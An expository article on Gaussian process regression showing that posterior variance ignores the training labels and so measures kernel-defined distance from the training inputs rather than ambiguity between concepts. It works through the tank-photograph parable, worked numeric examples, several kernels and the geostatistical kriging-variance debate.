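# Gaussian process posterior variance: a measure of input distance, not of ambiguity between concepts

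## Two reasons to be unsure: an unfamiliar input and an undecided concept

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for predicting a number from examples. For each new input, it returns a prediction and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A large variance is a natural cue to collect more data or hand the decision to a person. But there are two different reasons to doubt a prediction. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, or several rules may fit the training data equally well, so nobody could tell from the data alone which one the person who supplied the examples had in mind. In 2016, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their operators intend, described this second problem and counted a result about Gaussian processes as progress on it.

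### The tank photographs

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a story it calls a classic parable and credits to Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It performs so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They look through the photographs and find that the network has been sorting them by brightness, because every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud.

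This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on gwern.net, found no primary source and many contradictory versions, in which the network learns to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. It traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email reproduced in a LessWrong post, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls remarking after a talk on a tank-detecting network that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day. Taylor and colleagues add an anecdote from a named source, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. He told them that his laboratory had once prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and that a classifier then distinguished the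 bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

The parable works equally well as a thought experiment. Two rules reproduce every answer in the training set. One labels a tank Soviet if it is Soviet-made, and the other labels it Soviet if the picture is bright. The rules disagree only on a Soviet tank under cloud or an American tank in sunshine, and the set contains neither. One correctly labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would show which rule is wrong, while another thousand photographs like those already in the set would not.

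Taylor and colleagues call the resulting task inductive ambiguity identification, a name from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The system should detect when the training data leave a classification undecided and query the user "only when necessary". Much of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because a classifier could avoid errors by asking about every photograph, but it would then save the user no work.

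What the system asks also matters. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an encyclopedia-style article on the same problem, imagines a person who looks through the labelled photographs, sees several concepts the labels might refer to (tanks, sunny days, bright pictures) and asks, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" The article contrasts this with the usual way of learning by queries. A learner would probably find brightness first because it is a very simple concept. It would then test the boundary of that concept by showing the user random fields of pixels of intermediate brightness. The confused user answers "not a tank" each time, and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count. The learner was unsure about every case it asked about, but the queries refined the wrong concept.

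Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later put the idea in terms of probability in a talk that MIRI published in 2017 as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Her example is a classifier trained on house cats and dogs but no wild cats. When shown a wild cat, it should ideally answer "This is ambiguous." Taylor splits the learner's probability distribution over which function is correct into components, and treats ambiguity as not knowing which component is right. She assumes that the learner's starting beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give every function at least 1/k of the probability that the correct starting beliefs would give it, for some fixed number k. For example, a learner that put half its belief in the correct distribution and half in nonsense would meet the condition with k = 2. The hope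 is that such a learner can perform almost as well as one that knew from the start which half to trust.

The account leaves open how to split the beliefs. Beliefs about tanks divide neatly into "brightness" and "make of tank", but they also divide in countless other ways that no user would care about.

### Novel or familiar, ambiguous or settled

A *label* is the output observed for a training input, here "Soviet" or "American". The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions from inputs to outputs that a learner treats as possible. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over this class, the *prior*, before seeing any labels. It then reweights the functions by how well they account for the labels to get the *posterior*. A *concept* is a rule for assigning labels to inputs that the person labeling might have meant.

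*Novelty* is how far an input lies from the training inputs, by some stated measure of distance. *Concept ambiguity* occurs when several concepts fit the labelled data about equally well but give different answers for the input in question. The novelty of a new photograph can be calculated from the training photographs alone, but its concept ambiguity also depends on their labels, because the labels determine which concepts fit.

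The 2016 agenda did not distinguish an unfamiliar input from an undecided concept. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier to recognise that its training set has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, which concerns missing inputs. They also compare their problem with one from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and consider the underlying technical challenge the same. One remedy there is to detect novel inputs and behave cautiously. Treating the two kinds of uncertainty as one does little harm in the tank example, because a picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day is both a new combination and an ambiguous one. In daily life, either can easily occur without the other.

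Suppose a trainee in a café watches the manager clear out the fridge and then takes over the job. Every carton of milk the manager throws out is past its date and has been open for more than three days. Every carton the manager keeps is in date and has been open for a day at most. The manager may be going by the date or by how long the carton has been open.

- The next carton is the usual milk, in date and open since this morning. It is familiar and settled: both rules keep it.
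- Behind it stands a tub of coconut yoghurt, a product the trainee has never seen, two weeks past its date and open for ten days. It is novel but settled, because both rules throw it out.
- Then comes the usual milk again, open for four days, with one day left before its date. The trainee has handled dozens of cartons very like it. It is familiar and ambiguous.
- At the back sits a sealed cheese of some unknown kind, a month past its date. It is novel and ambiguous.

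The four-day-old milk must differ from every earlier carton, because concepts that fit every label without error agree on all the training inputs and can disagree only on new ones. But a new input on which they disagree can be very close to the training inputs, while the yoghurt is far from them and raises no question about what the manager meant.

The yoghurt is settled only if the trainee considers just those two rules. If the trainee also considers a third, "throw out old milk and leave everything else", the yoghurt becomes ambiguous too. Whether a case is ambiguous therefore depends on the rules under consideration, called the hypothesis class, as well as on the data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a learner that must find a rectangle with the positive examples inside and the negative ones outside. If the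 sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the data agree about two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the rectangles that fit no longer all agree about any of the three.

Novelty and concept ambiguity are both forms of *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data could remove. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of someone who is equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would resolve only the second doubt.

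The term "epistemic" is too coarse to separate an unfamiliar input from an undecided concept, and researchers disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) imagine a learner that has to estimate the probability of a "yes" and whose data have left it with two candidate models, one that puts the probability at 0 and another that puts it at 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining models must call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of remaining models must call it nearly minimal. Those who define it by distance from the training data cannot give an answer until they know where the data lie. A learner that looks at an American tank in the sun, with "brightness" and "make of tank" as its two surviving rules, is in the same situation, so whether its uncertainty score is high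 depends on which definition its designers used.

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer already uses the word "ambiguity" for something else. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for examples too unlike the training set, from ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the true relationship. It attributes ambiguity to labels that vary at random or to a hypothesis class that leaves out the truth, and stresses that more training data will not help in either case. The four-day-old milk fits neither category, because the carton looks like all the others, the manager's labels are consistent, and the true rule is among those the trainee is considering. Here more data would help, since a single answer from the manager would settle the question.

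### Where Gaussian processes come in

Taylor and colleagues observed that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident and do not flag ambiguous cases by default. They credited Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, with recent progress on this problem. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training, run the network many times on the same input, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the answers. They argue that this amounts to approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each layer feeds the next. They propose passing an input to a human when the spread is large, which is close to the alignment agenda's goal. A post office, for example, might do this with a zip code that its sorting machine cannot read confidently.

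A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve. The *kernel* encodes the assumptions about the function by taking two inputs and returning the prior covariance between the function's values there. Common kernels assign high covariance to values at nearby inputs and almost none to values at distant ones, so a measurement is informative mainly about the function near that input.

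A Gaussian process model of a wavy curve can be drawn as a band on a graph. Before any measurement, the band is broad and equally wide everywhere. If we then measure points scattered over the left and right of the graph but none in the middle, conditioning on them narrows the band where they are dense. The band stays wide in the middle and widens again beyond the last point on either side. Its width shows the *posterior variance*, the variance of the function's value at an input after conditioning on the training data.

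Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran nearly this experiment, with 15, 50 and 150 points around a gap. The Gaussian process gave the band just described, but dropout's band was about as wide over the gap as over the data. In their view, this does not support the claimed equivalence between the two methods in practice. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, had already objected on theoretical grounds that dropout changes the Bayesian model and that, on test problems with exact solutions, its predictions assign zero probability to the true model. Dropout therefore looks like a poor substitute for a Gaussian process, and the Gaussian process itself is the better test of the 2016 hope.

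Taylor and colleagues point out that a learner could represent ambiguity as a joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries, rather than as disagreement between explicit hypotheses. It would then be uncertain only about those answers. A Gaussian process has this form, which is another reason to take it seriously here.

The same authors also attach a condition to Bayesian methods in general. They write that a Bayesian learner could automatically become unsure about the right photographs if it has "the right variables", such as a variable L for how much light levels matter to the classification. The original photographs would not determine L, so the learner would stay unsure about every picture whose classification depends on it. A proof that dropout approximates some Gaussian process does not show that the process contains anything like L.

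Gal and Ghahramani's example of the method's appeal involves an unfamiliar input. They trained their networks, and a Gaussian process for comparison, on about 200 readings of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then asked for a prediction far beyond the last reading. All the models gave absurd values. Standard dropout did so with confidence, while the Gaussian process and the repeated-runs version of dropout attached a wide uncertainty band. That is a real advantage on an unfamiliar input, but the example does not test an undecided concept, because no one disputes what the readings were meant to record. In the tank photographs, the problem is that the labels line up with two features at once. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that in Gaussian process regression the posterior mean depends on the observed values while the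 variance does not. This leaves open whether such a variance can register an undecided concept at all, or responds only to an unfamiliar input.

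## Why the labels drop out of the posterior variance

Suppose the army researchers in the tank story had used Gaussian process regression, with 1 as the label for a Soviet tank and −1 for an American one. If they had fixed the kernel and the noise level in advance, they could have computed the posterior variance for a picture of a Soviet tank under cloud before anyone labelled the photographs. The calculation uses the photographs but not their labels, because when variables are jointly Gaussian, the variance of one given the others doesn't depend on the values the others take.

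### The model

*Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), sets out the standard model. An unknown function f has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and kernel k(x, x′). The zero mean is only a convenience, since anyone with a better prior guess can subtract it from the labels first. Each training label is the function's value plus some noise:

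yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The noise terms are Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of one another and of f. If the measurements are exact, σ² is zero.

The task is to predict f∗, the function's value at a new input x∗. The labels and f∗ are jointly Gaussian, so their covariances fully describe how they vary together:

- The covariance between labels i and j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), plus σ² when i and j are the same label. These numbers form the matrix K + σ²I, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
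- The covariance between label i and f∗ is k(xᵢ, x∗). These numbers form the column k∗.
- The variance of f∗ before any data is k(x∗, x∗).

All of these come from the inputs. They describe how the labels could vary, so a modeller can write them down without knowing the observed labels.

### Conditioning on the labels

With one training input, school algebra is enough. Write a for the variance of the label y, b for the prior variance of f∗, and c for the covariance between the two. The joint density of y and f∗ is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

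Q = (b y² − 2c y f∗ + a f∗²) / (ab − c²)

Completing the square in f∗ turns this into

Q = y²/a + (f∗ − (c/a) y)² / (b − c²/a)

To condition on the label, we hold y at its observed value and treat the joint density as a function of f∗. The first term is then constant, so it disappears when we rescale the density to integrate to 1. The second term gives a Gaussian with mean (c/a) y and variance b − c²/a, so the label affects only the mean.

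The first version of Q is a parabola in f∗. Its curvature depends only on the coefficient of f∗², which is a/(ab − c²). The label multiplies f∗ but not f∗², so changing the label shifts the parabola without changing its width.

With n training inputs the same steps work with matrices in place of a and c, and give the two standard formulas of Gaussian process regression:

posterior mean = k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

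posterior variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

Here y is the column of all n labels, ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. Both formulas contain the row k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹, which holds one weight per training input. The mean is the weighted sum of the labels. The variance is the prior variance minus the sum of the covariances k∗ under the same weights. This is the variance of the function itself, and adding σ² gives the variance of a new noisy label.

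Rasmussen and Williams remark that the variance depends only on the inputs and attribute this to the Gaussian distribution. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Robert Gramacy's online textbook on surrogate modelling, introduces the same fact with the word "curiously". It is a little odd, because most people would expect surprising data to leave them less sure of their predictions than data that matched their guesses.

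### Two training points, two sets of labels

A small example makes the oddity concrete. Take the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and prior variance 1:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)²)

Inputs close together then have covariance near 1, and inputs three units apart have covariance of about 0.01. Suppose two analysts each take exact measurements at x = 0 and x = 1. One gets the labels (1, 1) and the other gets (5, −5).

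| | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at x = 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Variance at x = 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Mean at x = 3 | 0.09 | −1.58 |
| Variance at x = 3 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

At 0.5, halfway between the measurements, both weights are 0.549. The first analyst predicts 0.549 + 0.549, or 1.10, which is slightly above both labels because functions under this prior tend to curve back toward zero on either side of the pair. The second analyst predicts 0 because the 5 and the −5 cancel. At 3, the weights are −0.112 for the measurement at 0 and 0.203 for the one at 1, so the steep fall from 5 to −5 still pulls the second analyst's prediction well below zero.

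The two analysts' variances are equal in both rows. Halfway between the measurements, almost all of the prior variance is gone, and each analyst's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.17. At 3, the measurements barely reduce the variance for either analyst.

The second set of labels, (5, −5), is extremely unlikely under this prior. The difference between the function's values at 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.89, so a drop of 10 is more than eleven standard deviations, and the prior density of these labels is about 10²⁷ times lower than that of (1, 1). A person who saw them would conclude that the kernel was wrong, probably because the real function varies much faster than a length scale of 1 allows. They would then be far less sure of the value at 0.5, but the formula still gives a posterior variance of 0.030 there.

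### The same result, one function at a time

The algebra shows that the labels drop out, but a method for simulating Gaussian processes makes it easier to see why. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, which is called Matheron's update rule after the geostatistician Georges Matheron. Geostatisticians have used it since the 1970s, though Matheron apparently considered it too obvious to publish.

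The usual way to simulate from the posterior is to work out its mean and covariance and then draw random functions with those properties. Matheron's rule works in the opposite order. First draw a whole function f from the prior, ignoring the data. It will miss the observed labels. Then add a correction, built from the kernel, that removes the misses:

posterior draw at x∗ = f(x∗) + k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − f(X) − ε)

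Here f(X) is the column of the drawn function's values at the training inputs. With exact measurements, σ² and ε are zero. For noisy labels, *Gaussian Processes Sampling with Sparse Grids under Additive Schwarz Preconditioner* (2024) gives the form above. In it, ε is a column of freshly simulated noise, so f(X) + ε is a complete set of simulated labels.

The observed labels y enter this formula once, and only by addition. If we replace them with other labels y′, every posterior draw changes by the same function, k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y′ − y), whichever f we started from. The whole bundle of curves moves together. Here are two invented prior draws, updated with each set of labels from the example:

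| | Prior draw at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Updated value at 0.5, labels (1, 1) | Updated value at 0.5, labels (5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| Second draw | −1.0, −0.9, −0.6 | 1.08 | −0.02 |
| Gap between draws | | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Switching labels lowers both draws by 1.10, the difference between the two posterior means, so the gap between the draws stays at 0.21. The same would happen with a million draws. The variance summarizes these gaps, so it does not change either.

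Changing the labels shifts every draw from the posterior by the same function. The labels therefore affect neither the variance at a single new input nor the covariance between the function's values at any two new inputs. They also don't affect the size or shape of the draws' deviations from the mean, so no measure of spread around the mean can recover information about the labels from this posterior.

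Wilson and colleagues derive the recipe by splitting f∗ into two parts, the best prediction of f∗ from the labels, which is k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and the remainder that this prediction misses. The covariance of f∗ with the labels is k∗ᵀ. The covariance of the prediction with the labels is k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(K + σ²I), which is also k∗ᵀ. The remainder is f∗ minus the prediction, so its covariance with every label is zero.

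The remainder, which is the function value minus its prediction from the labels, has zero covariance with the labels. For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so learning the labels doesn't change the remainder's distribution. Its variance is the posterior variance. Matheron's rule samples from the posterior by taking the remainder from a simulated function and adding the prediction from the real labels.

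The step from zero covariance to independence depends on the Gaussian assumption. Under other distributions, two quantities can have zero covariance and still be related. For example, the remainder might be positive or negative equally often whatever the labels are, but tend to be larger in size when the labels are large. Large labels would then be a reason to widen the error bars. A Gaussian model assumes there is no such relationship.

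### Scores computed from the variance

A system could use a more sophisticated measure than the variance to choose good questions. Two popular ones come from information theory, but for Gaussian process regression neither depends on the labels.

The first is the *entropy* of the predicted label, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, call it the most common criterion in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs a person should label next. If v is the posterior variance at an input, the new label there is Gaussian with variance v + σ², and its entropy is

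½ log(2πe (v + σ²))

The second is the *mutual information score*, also called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It measures how much the label at an input is expected to reveal about the unknown function. Some of the label's entropy is only noise, and would remain even if we knew the function exactly. That part equals ½ log(2πeσ²), and subtracting it leaves

½ log(1 + v/σ²)

Both expressions increase with v and contain nothing else that changes from input to input. Riis and colleagues point out that the two criteria are therefore equivalent for an ordinary Gaussian process with the same noise level everywhere. Both rank the candidate inputs in the same order as the plain variance does.

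The mutual information score requires some noise, because an exact measurement of a continuous quantity would give infinite information. With σ² = 0.01 in the two-point example, the variance at x = 0.5 rises slightly to 0.036, and the score is 0.77 nats there and 2.29 nats at x = 3 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A learner that used either the variance or the mutual information would ask about x = 3 before x = 0.5, whether its labels had been (1, 1) or (5, −5).

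Outside active learning, researchers also treat these quantities as general measures of what a model does not know. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still refers to the Gaussian process variance as the "posterior epistemic variance", and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes mutual information as the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. By that measure, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has the same epistemic uncertainty whatever the values of its training labels.

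Planning without the labels loses little if the kernel is right and the goal is to learn the function everywhere. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, consider a network of battery-powered temperature sensors, where the aim is to find the hottest places in a building from few readings. One approach is to learn the temperature everywhere first and then pick the highest point of the estimate. A simple strategy for the learning stage is to activate the sensor where the variance is largest at each step. They note that this rule does not depend on the readings, so an engineer could draw up the entire schedule before switching on the first sensor. The schedule is guaranteed to collect at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the information that the best set of the same size would provide.

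The labels do affect scores that combine the variance with the mean. Srinivas and colleagues study a rule for finding the maximum of a function, which picks the input where the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is largest. The labels influence that choice only through the mean. The same is true of a yes-or-no decision based on the sign of the prediction. In the noise-free example, the first analyst can be practically certain that the function is positive at 0.5, because the mean lies more than six standard deviations above zero. The second analyst has the same standard deviation but a mean of zero, so the probability is exactly one half.

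### What the result assumes

The derivation used the following assumptions, and each has a well-known way of failing.

- The prior over functions is Gaussian. The Student-t process, a relative of the Gaussian process with heavier tails, breaks this assumption, and its variance grows when the labels are more extreme than the kernel would suggest.
- The noise is Gaussian. Classification breaks this assumption when the model treats "Soviet" and "American" as categories instead of as the numbers 1 and −1.
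- The modeller knows the size of the noise. It may differ from input to input, which only puts different numbers on the diagonal of K + σ²I, but estimating it from the labels makes the variance depend on them.
- The modeller chooses the kernel, including its length scale and prior variance, without looking at the labels. Practitioners often break this assumption by picking the settings under which the observed labels are most probable. Riis and colleagues break it too, by averaging over many plausible settings instead of picking one.

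Some changes to the model still leave the posterior variance independent of the labels. The inputs can be numbers, photographs or anything else for which we can define a valid kernel. A randomly initialised neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity, and its architecture determines the kernel. Exact Bayesian regression with that kernel therefore also gives a variance that doesn't depend on the labels.

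The result also assumes that the training inputs are fixed. If a learner uses earlier labels to decide where to measure next, as in the search for a function's maximum, different labels can lead to different inputs and so to different variances. The labels then affect the variance only through the choice of inputs, so two learners with the same inputs, kernel and noise level have the same variance everywhere, even if their labels differ.

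These assumptions are about the model, so the algebra holds however badly the model fits the world. The labels (5, −5) nearly rule out the example's kernel, yet the variance at 0.5 is still 0.030. David MacKay warned of the general problem in the abstract of his 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, to which Riis and colleagues trace the entropy criterion. He wrote that his criteria for choosing data all assume a correct set of hypotheses, and that this could turn out to be their main weakness.

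## What the variance measures: distance as the kernel defines it

The posterior variance does not depend on the labels and tends to grow away from the training inputs, so it looks like a measure of novelty. The kernel defines how far apart inputs are, and this distance can differ greatly from distance on a map or a number line.

The case of one exact measurement shows how. The variance it leaves is b − c²/a, which is the same as

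posterior variance = b (1 − ρ²)

Here b is the prior variance at the new input, and ρ = c/√(ab) is the prior correlation between the function's values at the new input and the measured one. The measurement determines the new value completely if ρ is 1 or −1, and gives no information about it if ρ is 0. So two inputs are close in this sense when the function's values there are strongly correlated under the prior.

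With several training inputs, the posterior variance is the smallest average squared error that any weighted sum of the labels could achieve in predicting f∗. Together, the inputs can therefore reduce the variance more than any one of them would alone. In the two-point example, the variance at x = 0.5 would be 0.221 with either measurement alone and is 0.030 with both.

### The squared-exponential kernel: a constant minus a density

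Under the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation depends only on the ordinary distance between two inputs, measured in length scales. After one exact measurement, the posterior variance is 63 percent of its prior value one length scale away and 98 percent two length scales away.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why this kernel makes the variance a reasonable detector of unfamiliar inputs. They write it as

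posterior variance = k(x∗, x∗) − Σᵢ βᵢ k(x∗, xᵢ)

where the βᵢ are the same weights that multiply the labels in the posterior mean. The first term is the prior variance, which is constant for this kernel. The second is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training input. That resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating how thickly data lie in a region by putting a small bump on every data point and adding the bumps up. Loosely, then, the variance is a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

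The analogy is loose because the weights also change with x∗. They can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. In the two-point example, the weight at x = 3 for the measurement at 0 was −0.112. The analogy becomes accurate when the noise variance is much larger than the number of training points. The weights are then close to k(x∗, xᵢ)/σ², so the sum contains squared Gaussian bumps, which are narrower Gaussian bumps.

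With little noise and plenty of data, the relationship between variance and data density takes another form, because a density estimate can grow without limit but a variance cannot fall below zero. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and someone measures the function repeatedly at the same input. The first measurement cuts the variance from 1 to about 0.01. After that, the variance is roughly proportional to one over the number of measurements, so it falls to about 0.0001 after 100.

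Williams, Qazaz and colleagues derived this inverse relationship for models that are weighted sums of fixed functions in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995). They drew 1,000 inputs from a density with two humps, and a plot of the inverse variance closely followed the humps. They noted that the relationship holds only where data are dense, and that the noise in a new label far outweighs the uncertainty about the function there. They also noted that a single isolated training point is enough to pull the variance of the function at that point below the noise level. A system that asks a person whenever the variance is high would therefore usually stop asking about a region after the first answer.

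### The linear kernel: length in directions the data did not cover

Suppose the function is a weighted sum of the input's features, f(x) = xᵀw, and the weights w have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1. The covariance between the function's values at two inputs is then the linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xᵀx′.

Let X be the matrix with one training input in each row. The posterior density of the weights is proportional to

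exp(−½ wᵀw − |y − Xw|² / 2σ²)

As before, the labels move only the centre of this distribution. Its spread comes from the terms that contain w twice, which add up to −½ wᵀ(XᵀX/σ² + I)w, so the posterior covariance of the weights is the inverse of the matrix in brackets. The variance of f at a new input x is therefore

posterior variance = xᵀ (XᵀX/σ² + I)⁻¹ x

This variance is a sum of contributions from perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Each direction contributes the squared component of x along it, divided by 1 + s/σ², where s is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along the same direction. The contribution is close to zero when the training inputs extend far enough in that direction to make s large relative to σ², and it is the full squared component of x when they don't extend in that direction at all.

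For example, a shopper knows last year's prices and wants to use the totals on bills to learn how much the prices of apples and pears have changed. An input is the number of kilos of each fruit in the bag, the label is the change in the total, and the weights are the two unknown price changes. The noise variance is 1. The shopper has 100 bills, each for one kilo of apples and no pears.

| New bag | Ordinary distance from the training inputs | Posterior variance |
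|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of apples | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 kg of apples | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1 kg of pears | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Empty | 1 | 0 |

The three kilos of apples are farther from the old bills than the kilo of pears, but their variance is eleven times smaller because the shopper knows a lot about apples. The empty bag has zero variance, although nobody ever bought one, because its price cannot have changed. With the linear kernel, the variance also has no upper limit. A bag with 100 kilos of apples would have a variance of 99, because a small error in the price change per kilo is multiplied by 100.

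### The periodic kernel: far away but known

A periodic kernel suits functions that repeat exactly. With period p and length scale 1, it is

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p))

Under a periodic kernel, inputs any whole number of periods apart have correlation 1. Suppose we model the temperature at one place with a period of one year and a prior variance of 1, and measure it once, on 1 July, with a noise variance of 0.01. The posterior variance is 0.98 half a year later and 0.01 on 1 July a thousand years later. The last figure is right if the temperature repeats exactly every year, but far too low otherwise.

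D'Angelo and Henning used a periodic kernel to argue that good prediction and good novelty detection can conflict. They fitted 35 noisy points from about two cycles of a sine wave with a squared-exponential kernel and a periodic one. The mean squared error on test data was 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel and 0.014 for the periodic one. The two error ranges overlapped across runs, but the training data were also more probable under the periodic kernel. Beyond the last training point, the squared-exponential variance returned to its prior level. The periodic variance stayed low everywhere, so it could not show where the data ended.

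The periodic kernel's low variance far beyond the data is appropriate. Anyone who knows that the function is a repeating wave also knows its value there, so a wide error band would be a mistake. The low variance misleads only someone who reads it as distance along the number line.

### Clusters, rings and handwritten digits

Kernels derived from neural networks measure distance in ways that are harder to picture. D'Angelo and Henning compared the kernels of several infinitely wide networks with the squared-exponential kernel. They drew 20 training inputs from two round clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and treated the task as regression so that they could compute the posterior exactly.

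With the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low over the two clusters and high everywhere else. With the kernel of a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the pattern did not follow the clusters. The posterior mean matched the targets on the clusters in every case, so accuracy there did not reveal the difference. On a harder set of 50 points in two concentric rings, the ReLU kernel did not give high uncertainty in the empty centre or the gap between the rings.

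D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the density argument fails for the ReLU kernel. Its prior variance grows with the length of the input instead of staying constant. Its covariance also depends on the angle between inputs, so it does not fall steadily with distance. Their cosine network avoided both problems, and its variance looked just like that of the squared-exponential kernel.

The squared-exponential kernel is clearly the better novelty detector in two dimensions, but it loses this advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks with two digits each, such as telling 0 from 1. They trained on 1,000 images per task, with labels of −1 and 1, and checked whether the variance was higher for other digits and for FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. Each score below is the probability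 that a random unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a random familiar one, averaged over the tasks.

| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The density analogy fails because each image is a point in 784 dimensions, one per pixel. With a short length scale, 1,000 training images are too few to cover the space, so even an ordinary new digit is far from all of them. With a longer length scale, new digits count as close, but so do some pictures of clothing, because they are closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some digits are. D'Angelo and Henning found no length scale that avoided both errors.

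The ReLU kernel also produced errors. The most uncertain digit in the test set had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose these two images as extremes, so they don't contradict the score of 0.995. But a system that asked a person only when the variance exceeded some threshold could ask about that digit but not about the clothing. They also searched flat slices of the image space for the point with the lowest variance under the ReLU kernel, and the point they found hardly looked like a digit.

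### The dispute over the kriging variance

Geostatisticians argued about the same property long before this. They estimate quantities such as the grade of ore between drill holes, and call Gaussian process regression *kriging*, after the mining engineer Danie Krige. Instead of a kernel, they usually fit a variogram, which describes how much the values at two places tend to differ depending on the distance between them.

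In the appendix to a paper on trend models, Journel and Rossi called the kriging variance a "ranking of data configurations" that depends on the variogram. They wrote that it is generally not a measure of local accuracy because it ignores the data values. When a reader quoted this passage on a geostatistics mailing list, the mining engineer Gustavo Pilger agreed with it and recommended simulation instead. In *Pierre Goovaerts on Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, Goovaerts (1998) wrote that using the kriging variance will just lead you to take more samples where you have few, and that you don't need geostatistics to do that.

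Suppose two sites each lie 50 metres from the nearest four drill holes. The four holes around the first site all contain about 2 grams of gold per tonne, while those around the second contain 0, 3, 11 and 40. The kriging variance is the same at both sites, but a geologist would trust the estimate at the first site more.

The defence is that the variance is correct when the model is correct. If the grades are Gaussian and equally variable throughout the area, the kriging variance is the average squared error at each site, and the labels add no information about that error. On this view, the four holes at the second site are evidence that the model is wrong. Goovaerts similarly says that the method assumes errors of equal variability everywhere, which is rare in practice because the local variance of the data usually changes across an area.

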